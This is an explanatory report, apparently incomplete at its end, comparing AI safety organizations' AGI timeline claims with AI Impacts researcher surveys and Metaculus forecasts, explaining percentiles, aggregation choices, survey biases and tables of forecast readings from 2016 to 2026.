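# AI safety organizations' timeline claims compared with expert surveys and forecasting platforms of the same date

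## What is compared, and how to compare it fairly

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, though each forecaster defines it slightly differently. AI safety organizations, which work to keep advanced AI from doing catastrophic harm, often tell donors, recruits and the public when they expect AGI. Over the same years, AI researchers in surveys, forecasters with strong track records, and users of the prediction website Metaculus have also forecast when it will arrive. Comparing the organizations' dates with those forecasts shows whether the organizations predicted AGI earlier than informed opinion at the time, later, or at about the same date.

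In this report, a *pitch* is a public text in which a safety organization, or a person speaking for its cause, asks readers for money, work or support. A *timeline claim* states when AGI or a similar event will arrive, or how likely it is to arrive by a given year. A pitch is *ahead* of an outside forecast if its date is earlier at the same probability, or its probability is higher by the same date, and *behind* if the reverse is true.

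### Why the date matters in an appeal

When AGI arrives affects what a donor or recruit should do. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, considers three cases, in which AI takes over all AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Outreach to high-school and college students is worth much less in the 2027 case than in the other two, as is backing a candidate for state office who might later reach national office. Detailed plans that use existing techniques are worth most if AGI comes early.

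If the date is 2027, Forethought expects a shortage of skilled people rather than funds, because tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well in so little time. On this reasoning, an early date strengthens an appeal to a researcher who can start at once but somewhat weakens an appeal to a large donor.

The philosopher Toby Ord gives a smaller example in *Broad timelines* (2026). A book needs about five years from first plan to real influence. Ord defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong and that is doubling the pace of science and technology. He puts the chance of it arriving within five years at 1 in 5, so the book project keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. If a writer thought the chance was 1 in 2, the project would keep half.

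Timeline estimates can also persuade people. In *Enough about AI timelines we already know what we need to*, the leader of PauseAI US, a group that lobbies for an indefinite halt to frontier AI development, grants that a good estimate can be a "tool for outreach" but argues that most revisions shouldn't change anyone's plans. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe that optimistic forecasts attract funding and talent and may speed up the development they predict.

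An organization that depends on donations has a motive to name an early year for AGI, and many of its staff took the job because they already thought AGI was near. These facts don't make the year wrong, but they are reason enough to check it. A reader with no expertise can at least find out whether people without the same motive were giving similar dates.

### The outside forecasts

Surveys of AI researchers sample people who have published at the field's main conferences. The best known is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts first ran in 2016. Surveys of safety researchers sample people who work on the risks. These researchers know the arguments about risk well, and many entered the field because they found them convincing. Superforecasters are people with top accuracy records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-range political and economic questions.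 Several research projects have assembled panels of them to forecast AI. Metaculus combines its users' forecasts into a community prediction and scores the forecasts for accuracy, but users don't stake money on them.

None of these can be treated as the correct answer. Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody had a track record on AGI, because no forecast of it had come due, and they cite an analysis of 95 older predictions in which experts' dates looked just like non-experts'. Each group also has its own weaknesses. In *Shrinking AGI timelines* (March 2025), 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity that urges readers to work on AI risk, noted that researchers surveyed in 2022 did not expect AI to write simple Python code until about 2027. AI could do it by 2024 at the latest. So an organization's claim that agreed with the outside forecasts was reasonable by the standards of its time, but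 it may still have been wrong.

### Probabilities, percentiles and medians

A careful forecaster spreads probability over many years rather than naming one. Forecasters usually report the result as *cumulative probability*, the chance that the event has happened by a given date. It might be 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 80% by 2090. Within a single forecast, the figure cannot fall as the date gets later.

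A *percentile* gives the same information in reverse, as the year in which the forecast reaches a chosen probability. In the example above, 2030 is the 10th percentile and 2045 is the 50th, or *median*. The forecaster thinks AGI is as likely to arrive by 2045 as to arrive later or never. The span from the 10th percentile to the 90th is an 80% interval.

The mean is little use for comparing timelines. As *What do you mean by a two year AGI timeline* explains, if a forecaster gives some chance to AGI never arriving, the mean of their forecast arrival date is infinite or undefined. The median is still a finite date as long as that chance is below half.

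Surveys add a complication because the respondents' individual forecasts have to be combined. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 AI Impacts survey by taking the median response at each point on the probability curve. On a measure that merges the survey's questions about automating all tasks and all occupations, the median probability was 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103. Respondents disagreed widely about 2048, with a quarter giving less than 1% and another quarter giving more than 60%. An organization's timeline can therefore be much shorter than the survey's headline forecast and still match the views of many respondents. Adamczewski recommends quoting two points on the curve where possible, and never only the 50% year.

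### The most likely year is not the median year

A forecaster's single most likely year for AGI, called the *mode*, usually comes before the median. AGI cannot arrive in the past, but it could take fifty years or several centuries, so the year-by-year probability rises to a peak fairly soon and then declines over a long tail. Much of the total probability is in that tail. When less than half of the total falls at or before the peak, the median is later than the mode.

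Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, is a good example because he publishes his whole probability distribution. Ord reproduces a version current in early 2026, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The distribution peaked in 2028, yet Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050, so the 90% mark came more than twenty years after the median. Kokotajlo could have accurately given his timeline as either 2028 or 2030, depending on whether he reported the peak or the median.

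Comparing an older forecast's mode with a newer one's median misstates how much the forecast has changed. In early 2026, AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objected that the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and other newspapers had compared the group's old most likely year with newer figures based on medians. Part of the delay the newspapers reported was only the difference between a mode and a median.

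Some pitches name a year without giving a probability. *What do you mean by a two year AGI timeline* guesses that most people who talk this way mean the median, but allows that some have no particular statistic in mind. According to Ord's essay, most people take a named year as the point when they can start complaining that the event has not happened. A year alone is therefore weak evidence of a 50% claim, and the best guide to its meaning is what else the writer said in the same months.

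### Rules for a fair comparison

The two forecasts should date from the same time, concern the same event and use the same probability level.

The date of a forecast matters because opinion has moved so quickly. 80,000 Hours compared the years by which five groups gave a 25% chance of AGI. Using the same probability for every group was right, but the forecasts came from different years. Metaculus users gave 2027 in January 2025, while a panel of superforecasters, using the same definition of AGI, gave 2047 in 2022. Some of that twenty-year gap is real disagreement, and some is due to the release of ChatGPT between the two forecasts, which shortened many people's estimates, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges.

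It is harder to make sure that the forecasts are about the same event. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the year by which respondents gave a 50% chance was 2047 when the question was about machines doing every task, and 2116 when it was about machines doing every occupation. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists (probably inside one company), when it is widely deployed, and when it measurably changes the economy. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

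Exact matches between claims and forecasts are rare, but an imperfect match can still show which timeline is shorter. If an organization's claim gives an earlier date than a forecast does, at the same probability, for a more demanding event, the organization has the shorter timeline, though the size of the gap is unclear. If the claim gives the earlier date for an easier event, we can't tell which timeline is shorter without further information.

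Now the arithmetic, with invented numbers. An organization writes in a pitch that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. In a survey from the same month, about the same event, researchers put the chance at 20% by 2030 and 50% by 2040. There are two ways to state the gap:

- **In years, at equal probability.** Both forecasts reach 50%, the pitch in 2030 and the survey in 2040. The pitch is 10 years ahead.
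- **In percentage points, by the same year.** For 2030 the pitch has 50% and the survey 20%. The pitch is 30 points ahead.

The organization's claim and the estimate it is compared with disagree, even though both mention 2030. They would have agreed if the organization had written "a 20% chance by 2030".

A comparison needs both the difference in probability and the difference in years, because the conversion between them depends on how steeply the forecast rises. In Adamczewski's version of the 2023 survey, the middle respondent's probability rises 60 points in 55 years, or about one point a year. At that rate, a 10-point difference equals roughly nine years, so a modest disagreement about probability can look very large when reported in dates. On a steep curve, the same 10 points might equal a year or two.

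Two forecasts can even swap places. The research group Epoch AI, in a review of timeline forecasts, listed each one both ways, by year and by probability. Two of its rows belong to Samotsvety, a team of highly rated forecasters, and Ajeya Cotra, who built an influential model of AI timelines:

| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
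| Samotsvety | 28% | 60% | 89% | 2024 | 2043 | 2104 |
| Cotra | 15% | 60% | 97% | 2026 | 2040 | 2077 |

Samotsvety gave nearly twice Cotra's probability for 2030 but had a later median, so which forecast counts as earlier depends on whether one compares the 2030 probabilities or the medians. The definitions also differ somewhat, as Epoch AI warns for its whole list, so the rows are better evidence of how each forecast spreads probability over time than of which forecast was earlier.

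Some of Epoch AI's figures are also interpolated from a smooth curve fitted to the points a forecaster stated. These figures deserve less trust than the stated points because the curve can misrepresent the forecaster's view. For the funder Holden Karnofsky, the curve passed 10% in 2024 and reached 24% by 2030, whereas Karnofsky had only written of "more than a 10% chance" by 2036. Epoch AI acknowledged that the fit would miss important parts of his view.

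Some claims, such as "AGI could come soon", can't be compared because they give neither a date nor a probability, so no survey or outcome could contradict them. Others can be compared only in part. In the discussion under the essay, Ord suggests telling the public that leading forecasters cannot rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. The 2040 claim can be checked against a survey because "probably" means more than 50%, but the 2030 claim is too vague to check because "cannot rule out" fits 2% as well as 40%.

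### What experts believed and what a writer could cite

Survey results are published months after researchers answer the questions. AI Impacts surveyed researchers in the fall of 2023. 80,000 Hours dates the resulting paper 5 January 2024, and Sarma and colleagues cite a journal version from October 2025. In December 2023, the latest published survey in the series was therefore the one from 2022, which gave 2060 as the 50% year for machines doing every task. But researchers had already given AI Impacts answers that worked out to 2047. A 50% year of 2040 published that month would have been twenty years earlier than the 2022 survey's result but only seven years earlier than the result from the 2023 answers.

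Whether a pitch was ahead of the experts depends on what they believed at the time, but whether its writer represented them fairly depends on what had been published, since nobody can cite an unpublished survey. Because published surveys lag behind current beliefs, a writer who accurately quotes last year's survey may also be behind the experts without knowing it. Metaculus largely avoids this problem because it shows its community forecast as it changes.

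### How the cases were chosen

The pitches compared here are not a random sample. All have a known date and come from prominent organizations or people, and those that give a probability for a particular year took priority. This selection probably biases the comparison in two directions. Startling dates spread more widely than cautious ones, so well-known pitches may predict earlier dates than typical ones. But writers who state probabilities tend to be more careful, and the vaguest and most urgent appeals are left out because they contain nothing to measure. Counting how many of these pitches predict earlier dates than the surveys and forecasting platforms therefore doesn't show how often safety organizations in general do so.

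A systematic study would do better, but a non-exhaustive web search found none that compares safety organizations' appeals with forecasts of the same date. The nearest substitute is a review by Sarma and colleagues, which covers forecasting methods rather than appeals and which they say is not systematic. They add that most past predictions about AI were informal, had fuzzy targets, and were not tracked systematically.

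## Surveys of AI researchers, 2016 to 2024

Katja Grace of AI Impacts surveyed large numbers of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, asking when machines will be able to do everything that human workers do. Almost all the questions in the survey, called the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), stayed the same, so the answers show how opinion in the field changed over most of the years when safety organizations were making their appeals.

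Two of the questions ask about human-level AI. *High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Full automation of labor* (FAOL) exists when machines could do the same for every occupation. For both questions, AI Impacts tells respondents to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to judge whether the machines could exist, not whether anyone would adopt them.

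Both events are more demanding than AGI in the usual sense, because "every task" includes physical work such as plumbing as well as programming. An organization can therefore predict an earlier date for AGI than survey respondents predict for HLMI without disagreeing with them.

### Who answered and what they expected

AI Impacts invited recent authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two major machine-learning conferences, to take its 2016 and 2022 surveys. The 2022 survey ran from June to August and invited a random half of the people who had published at the two conferences in 2021, according to *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022).

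The 2023 round was much larger. Grace, Stewart and colleagues write in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) that they added four more publication venues and reached 18,459 working email addresses. They got 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) says the survey ran from 11 October, when a pilot began, to 24 October. People in the pilot replied considerably more often when offered $50, so AI Impacts then offered it to everyone.

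To keep the survey short, each respondent saw only a random selection of the questions. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the one about FAOL. In 2016 the numbers were 259 and 97, so that year's FAOL dates come from fewer than a hundred people. Grace and colleagues report these years for the first three rounds:

| Round | Respondents | HLMI, 10% chance | HLMI, 50% chance | FAOL, 10% chance | FAOL, 50% chance |
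|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

The 50% date for HLMI hardly changed for six years. It then moved 13 years earlier between the second and third survey rounds, a fourteen-month period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4.

Researchers in 2016 gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, an earlier date than respondents gave in either later round. An organization that in 2016 claimed a 10% chance within a decade would therefore have agreed with the researchers, while one that claimed a 50% chance by 2040 would have put that date about twenty years earlier than they did.

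The 2022 figure for HLMI sometimes appears as 2059 because Grace (2022) first reported a 50% chance within 37 years. AI Impacts later cleaned the data more thoroughly and made small changes to its code, and the same answers then gave 2060. Grace also described the timeline as about eight years shorter than in 2016, comparing the 45 years remaining in 2016 with the 37 remaining in 2022. Six of those eight years had passed between the surveys, so the forecast date had moved only two years earlier.

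### From answers to a date

AI Impacts calculated the 2047 figure, which no respondent gave directly, in three steps, each involving a choice that could have been made differently.

In the first step, half the respondents got a *fixed-probabilities* question, which asked in how many years HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The other half got a *fixed-years* question, which asked how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 40 years. (Other questions used 50 years instead of 40. The difference began as a mistake in an earlier round, and AI Impacts kept it to keep the rounds comparable.) Either way, each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability.

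The second step turns the three pairs into a complete forecast. AI Impacts fits a *gamma distribution* to each person's answers. This is a standard curve that starts at zero, rises to a single peak or falls from the start, and has a long tail to the right. Two numbers determine it, one for its shape and one for its scale. In cumulative form it gives a probability $F(t)$ that HLMI exists within $t$ years. The fitting procedure picks the curve with the smallest total squared error,

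$$\sum_{i=1}^{3}\left(p_i - F(t_i)\right)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the respondent attached to year $t_i$.

In the third step, AI Impacts averages the curves by taking the mean of all respondents' probabilities for each future year. The 50% date is the year in which this mean reaches 50%. If there were only two respondents, and for 2047 one curve stood at 90% and the other at 10%, the mean would be 50% and the 50% date would be 2047, although neither respondent thought the chances were even.

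Averaging the years themselves would not work because some respondents wrote "never" or "infinity", which AI Impacts entered as 100 million years. With those answers included, the mean of the years people gave for a 50% chance of FAOL is roughly 780,000.

The wording of the first step has a large effect. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that the fixed-probabilities group gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years and the fixed-years group within 34, so the same survey could have produced a headline of 2040 or 2057. Earlier rounds showed the same pattern. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so AI Impacts weights them equally. The drop between 2022 and 2023 doesn't depend on this choice, since even 34 years is less than the combined 2022 figure of 37.

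### Other curves and other averages

Adamczewski reran the 2023 analysis to see how much the second and third steps matter. The gamma curve seemed to be the weak point, because a curve with two parameters can't in general pass through three points, and squared error handles the misfit badly. In more than 15% of cases, the fitted curve closely matched two of a respondent's answers but missed the third by a wide margin. One respondent had put the chance at 90% after 150 years (odds of 9 to 1), but the fitted curve put it at 99.98% (odds of several thousand to 1).

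Adamczewski tried a different measure of error, several other standard distributions, and a flexible curve that passes through all three points exactly. The combined curve barely changed under any of them, perhaps because most of the original fits were acceptable.

The choice of average matters much more. If three respondents gave 2%, 5% and 80% for some early year, their mean would be 29% and their median 5%. If they gave 30%, 95% and 99% for a much later year, their mean would be 75% and their median 95%. On every question that Adamczewski plotted, the median of the real answers is also below the mean at first and above it later. The median therefore reaches low probabilities at later dates than the mean does, and high probabilities at earlier dates.

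The early part of the curve matters most for checking a claim about the next ten years. AI Impacts' published method gives HLMI a 20% chance by 2031. Adamczewski's preferred version, which uses the median and pools the HLMI and FAOL answers, doesn't reach 20% until 2048. An organization that gave human-level AI a 20% chance by 2031 would have matched the researchers under the first method and been 17 years ahead of them under the second.

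Neither calculation is clearly right. Adamczewski reports "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement, and chose it partly for convenience, since it gives the same result whether one combines probabilities or years. Some forecasting researchers prefer a third method, the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to people who are nearly certain. It fails here unless extreme answers are capped, because many respondents answered 0% or 100%, and a single such answer overrides all the rest. With caps at about 10% and 90%, it roughly reproduces the published curve. So the published curve gives little more weight to a researcher who puts the chance of HLMI by 2040 at one in a thousand than to one who puts it at one in ten.

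Individual answers also vary widely around the averages. Among respondents whom AI Impacts asked for the probability of HLMI within 20 years, the middle 70% gave answers from 4% to 75%. For FAOL by 2080 or 2100, most answers cluster near 0% or near 100%, so a combined figure near 50% reflects the views of very few respondents. Researchers seem unaware of how much they disagree. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how far they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, only 10% said "a lot".

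### Tasks and occupations

The 50% dates for HLMI and FAOL are 77 years apart in the 2016 round, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023, although by definition the two should arrive at about the same time. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, or one long and complicated task, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation would be left.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know why, and offer several possible reasons. Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so people who expect a war or a collapse might give later dates for FAOL. The FAOL question also comes after respondents have said when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and have named an occupation they expect to be among the last to be automated (most often one in computer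 and mathematical work). Thinking about particular jobs may bring to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not. Some people may also picture physical labor when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task".

Others may think of jobs actually disappearing, despite the instruction to ignore adoption. Sarma and colleagues make the same mistake in their RAND review, where they describe the FAOL estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

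Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* that the contrast between the two sets of dates makes no sense. A reader replied that people may take a "task" to mean something self-contained, like writing a function or translating a page. A machine could then do every task and still be unable to do a job, which involves deciding what needs doing and working on it for months. This reading would make the two answers consistent, but the HLMI date would then be a forecast of something less than its definition states, closer to a very capable assistant than to a replacement for all workers.

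The disruption clause can't plausibly explain much of the gap. It could move the 50% date from 2047 to 2116 only if respondents thought a catastrophe would very likely halt AI research within a few decades, and nothing else in their answers suggests that they do. The series of occupations and the different readings of "task" are more plausible explanations, but AI Impacts has not tested them separately.

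The HLMI and FAOL questions produced different dates, so a writer who quotes only one has in effect chosen the answer. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cite the 2023 results and found seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the earlier HLMI date and one gave both, although the 2024 paper includes both in its abstract. Grace also used only the HLMI answers for the headline figure when announcing the 2022 survey, but openly noted that it "biasedly" left out the FAOL answers.

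Quoting only one of the two dates affects how early a safety organization's timeline appears. A claim of even odds by 2040 is 7 years earlier than the HLMI date in the 2023 survey and 76 years earlier than the FAOL date. An organization that quotes only HLMI makes its view look close to the mainstream, while a critic who quotes only FAOL can make the same view look eccentric.

Adamczewski's remedy is to treat the two questions as versions of one and pool the answers with equal weight, which puts the 50% date at 2073. A single figure makes it harder to pick whichever date suits an argument. But quoting both dates is safer, though clumsier, because respondents may have had two different events in mind, in which case 2073 is not a forecast for either.

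### The fourth round and its delay

Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024. The results took far longer to appear than before. Grace had announced the 2022 results in August 2022, when that survey's fieldwork was barely over, and the 2023 results came out within three months. In July 2025, Grace wrote in a forum thread, AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), that the 2024 results should be out soon. In October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods still described them as "coming soon". AI Impacts' website lists the full report under September 2026, 21 months after the researchers answered.

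The subtitle of *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", suggests that expectations had moved earlier again, but at least one estimate moved later. Todd gives about 2054 as the median estimate for when AI would solve a long-standing mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The 2023 estimate was 27 years, or 2050. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, the same month the report is filed under.

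For almost two years, anyone who wanted to know what AI researchers believed had to use answers from October 2023. Sarma and colleagues, writing in early 2026, correctly present 2047 as the result of the most recent large published survey of experts. By then, the answers were more than two years old, and the date had moved by 13 years in the fourteen months between that survey and the previous one.

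Citing papers by publication year makes this worse. The 2023 survey results appeared in a journal in October 2025, so the RAND review cites them as "Grace et al., 2025". A reader who takes 2025 as the year of the survey will think the answers are two years more recent than they are.

If researchers had moved to earlier dates by 2026, as the fourth report's subtitle implies, then comparing an appeal from that year with the 2047 date overstates how much earlier its timeline was than theirs.

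### Objections and replies

The most common complaint about the survey is its low response rate. In 2023, 85% of the researchers with working addresses did not reply. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that many researchers who aren't worried about AI never opened the survey, and that they would have answered differently. The comment is about risk, but nonresponse could also bias the dates, because people who think human-level AI is centuries away have less reason to answer questions about it. If many of them did not respond, researchers as a whole expect human-level AI later than the published dates, and safety organizations' predictions of early arrival are further from researchers' opinion than they seem.

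Grace and colleagues described the subject only vaguely in their emails so that interest in AI risk would not affect who clicked, and the $50 gave people with no interest in the subject a reason to take part. They also point out that a 15% response rate is normal for a survey of this size, since mailings to more than 20,000 people typically get about 10%.

A normal response rate can still produce a biased sample, so the 2023 survey's comparisons between groups are more informative than its response rate. Invitees with over 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average invitee, but neither citations nor years in the field had a significant effect on forecasts of HLMI. People who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the only conferences in the earlier rounds, gave much the same answers as the full 2023 sample, so the wider invitation list does not explain the 13-year drop.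 In the journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues add that most groups responded at similar rates.

Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. A change in the mix of respondents' countries could therefore shift the overall date by a few years.

These checks rule out several kinds of bias in the sample, but not the one the commenter had in mind, because nobody knows the opinions of the people who didn't reply. The 13-year change between rounds is more reliable than the dates themselves, since a bias of the same size in both rounds would largely cancel out.

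A second objection is that AI Impacts belongs to the same community as many of the organizations whose claims one might check against its survey. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety groups, paid for the 2023 round. The paper's acknowledgments include Ajeya Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecasts are among the best known in that community, and Kokotajlo had co-written an earlier AI Impacts report with Grace. A sceptic could reasonably ask whether AI Impacts would design a survey that showed organizations in its own community to be wrong.

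There is little sign that these ties affected the answers. The team registered its analysis plan in advance and published the anonymized data. Most of the wording dates from 2016, so nobody could have adjusted it to produce the drop in 2023. The results also gave little support to the community's best-known forecasters. In 2022 the survey's 50% date for HLMI was 2060, twenty years later than Cotra's own median, though for a different event. The ties could more easily have influenced which results got attention, but the evidence for that is mixed, since the 2022 announcement led with HLMI and the 2024 paper gave both dates.

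The most serious objection is that being able to build AI does not make someone able to forecast it. Grace and colleagues concede this. Their respondents have no known special skill at forecasting, and experts in other fields have often forecast badly. A change of wording that doubles the forecast time to HLMI is also evidence that many respondents had no settled view to report.

The 2023 answers were also inconsistent. They dated machines that can do *every* task to 2047, three years before machines that can solve a famous open problem in mathematics. Between 2022 and 2023, the date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, but the dates for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. If researchers had based their HLMI dates on their expectations about particular abilities, the two should have moved by more similar amounts. The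 HLMI answers probably followed a general mood about AI, which changed a great deal in the year after ChatGPT's release.

Grace and colleagues defend the survey by arguing that averaging many poor guesses can give a fairly good one, and that AI researchers at least know the technology and how fast it has moved. Averaging helps only if the errors point in different directions. If everyone in the field underestimates progress for the same reason, the average of 1,714 answers will underestimate it too. Researchers' knowledge of the technology is a good reason to count their views as evidence, but not to prefer them to the views of people with a record of accurate forecasts.

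## Metaculus forecasts, 2020 to 2026

AI Impacts surveyed researchers only four times in eight years, but Metaculus has kept its two main questions about AGI open since 2020, so readers can compare a safety organization's timeline claim from almost any later month with a forecast of the same date. Metaculus forecasts need careful reading because the questions are narrow, the forecasters vary from month to month, and many of them read the same websites as the staff of safety organizations.

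### What the two questions ask

The *weak AGI question*, number 3479, opened on 18 January 2020 and asks when someone will publicly announce the first "weakly general" AI system. Its background text cited surveys in which researchers' dates ran from 2040 to well past 2100, and invited users to narrow the range. In the wording of March 2023, which Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces, one system must be able to do all of the following:

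- pass a Turing test, in which judges talk to a machine and try to tell it from a person, at the standard of the Loebner Silver Prize for chatbots
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense that asks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to
- match the 75th percentile of students on the full mathematics section of the SAT, the American college-admission exam, using only images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
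- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The *AGI question*, number 5121, opened on 23 August 2020 and sets harder tests. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another forecasting site, lists them:

- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask difficult questions designed to expose the machine
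- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from written instructions, once it has suitable robotic equipment
- answer at least 75% of questions correctly in every subject, and 90% on average, in a broad test of knowledge by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS, with one answer counted for each.

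Both questions require a "unified" system, one that can, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question or report its progress during the game or the assembly. A bundle of specialized programs would not count. A public demonstration, a credible statement by the developers, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts can settle either question. The answer is the date the public first learned of the system, even if the judging comes later. Leong (2023) pointed out in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* that a system a company keeps secret doesn't count.

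Metaculus has since relaxed both sets of tests. It dropped the limit on SAT exams in the training data, and a February 2026 copy of the AGI question in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* requires only the 90% average on the knowledge test, not 75% in every subject. These small changes mean that forecasts from 2021 and 2026 were not about exactly the same event.

Neither event would require the automation of all work. *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (Leong, 2022) reported a sudden fall in the forecast, and Ryan Carey warned in a comment that one system could pass four nearly solved tests and still be far from automating all human work. The Metaculus tests set no limit on cost, unlike the AI Impacts definition of HLMI, and they don't check whether a system can manage a project for months. The model car test requires only one successful demonstration, which wouldn't show that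 the same system could work as a plumber.

The robotics test can also make the AGI question harder to satisfy than the usual definition of AGI. If a system could do any scientist's or lawyer's desk work but couldn't assemble the model car, the question would stay open. An appeal about desk-work AGI can therefore give a somewhat earlier date without contradicting the Metaculus forecast, but if its date is earlier than the forecast for the weak AGI question, its timeline is clearly shorter than Metaculus's.

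### How Metaculus combines the forecasts

Each user spreads probability over possible dates. Metaculus combines these forecasts into a community prediction, a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. This is meant to reflect big changes of opinion without following a few outliers. A forecast stands until its owner revises or withdraws it, so without the weighting, a user who forecast once in 2020 and never came back would count as much as one who had just tried the latest AI model.

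In the formula Metaculus used in 2022, each user's latest forecast gets a number $n$, from 1 for the oldest to $N$ for the newest, and a weight

$$w(n) \propto e^{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Metaculus's weighting heavily favors the newest forecasts. With 300 forecasters, the latest 17 hold about 40% of the total weight, so a few active users can move the forecast date within days.

Metaculus also shows a range around the median, from the 25th percentile to the 75th. Forecasters therefore give even odds that the true date lies outside it. The range is much narrower than the 80% intervals many individual forecasters publish.

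### The readings

Several writers recorded Metaculus' forecasts at the time. *Mantic Monday 4/18/22*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, covered the April 2022 drop. Hadshar, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, recorded both medians on 31 October 2022. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gave both dates in 2023, after GPT-4 came out, and compared them with earlier ones. Later forecasts for the easier question come from Metaculus' own pages, beginning with *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*.

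**Weak AGI question**

| Reading | Median | Middle half of the probability | Forecasters | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | | about 20 | The Decoder |
| August 2020 | 2032 | | | Leong (comment) |
| October 2021 | 2047 | | | Leong (comment) |
| Early 2022 | October 2042 | | | The Decoder |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | | 354 | Leong |
| 18 April 2022 | 2033 | | | *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* |
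| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | | | Hadshar |
| 2023 | January 2026 | | 747 | The Decoder |
| Around January 2025 | December 2026 | Sept 2025 – Oct 2029 | 1,554 | Metaculus |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | Dec 2025 – May 2030 | 1,663 | Metaculus |
| July 2026 | September 2027 | Sept 2026 – Nov 2029 | about 1,800 | Metaculus |

The figures in Leong's post and the comments under it fit the weak AGI question, though they are easy to mistake for the AGI question's because the text mentions only "the first AGI". Leong reported a six-year fall to 2036. Shortly before, the weak AGI question had stood at 2042 and the AGI question at about 2057.

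*Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) gives a figure for the AGI question from spring 2024. Most of the later figures again come from Metaculus, starting with *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

**AGI question**

| Reading | Median | Middle half of the probability | Forecasters | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | mid-2057 | | | The Decoder |
| 31 October 2022 | 2040 | | | Hadshar |
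| 24 March 2023 | about 2033 | | | Leong |
| 2023 | October 2031 | | | The Decoder |
| May 2024 | 2032 | | | *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* |
| December 2024 | January 2032 | July 2027 – Apr 2043 | 1,437 | Metaculus |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | Oct 2026 – Apr 2038 | 1,499 | Metaculus |
| August 2025 | July 2032 | Nov 2027 – Dec 2041 | 1,741 | Metaculus |
| October 2025 | May 2033 | | | Metaculus |
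| 26 February 2026 | April 2033 | | about 1,800 | Longterm Wiki |
| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | | about 1,800 | Longterm Wiki |
| July 2026 | November 2030 | Mar 2028 – Oct 2036 | about 1,900 | Metaculus |

Metaculus's list of AI questions showed the same forecast dates, to the day, on 26 July and 26 October 2026. The list had probably not refreshed in between, so the figures are more reliable as July forecasts than as October ones.

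### Not a steady fall

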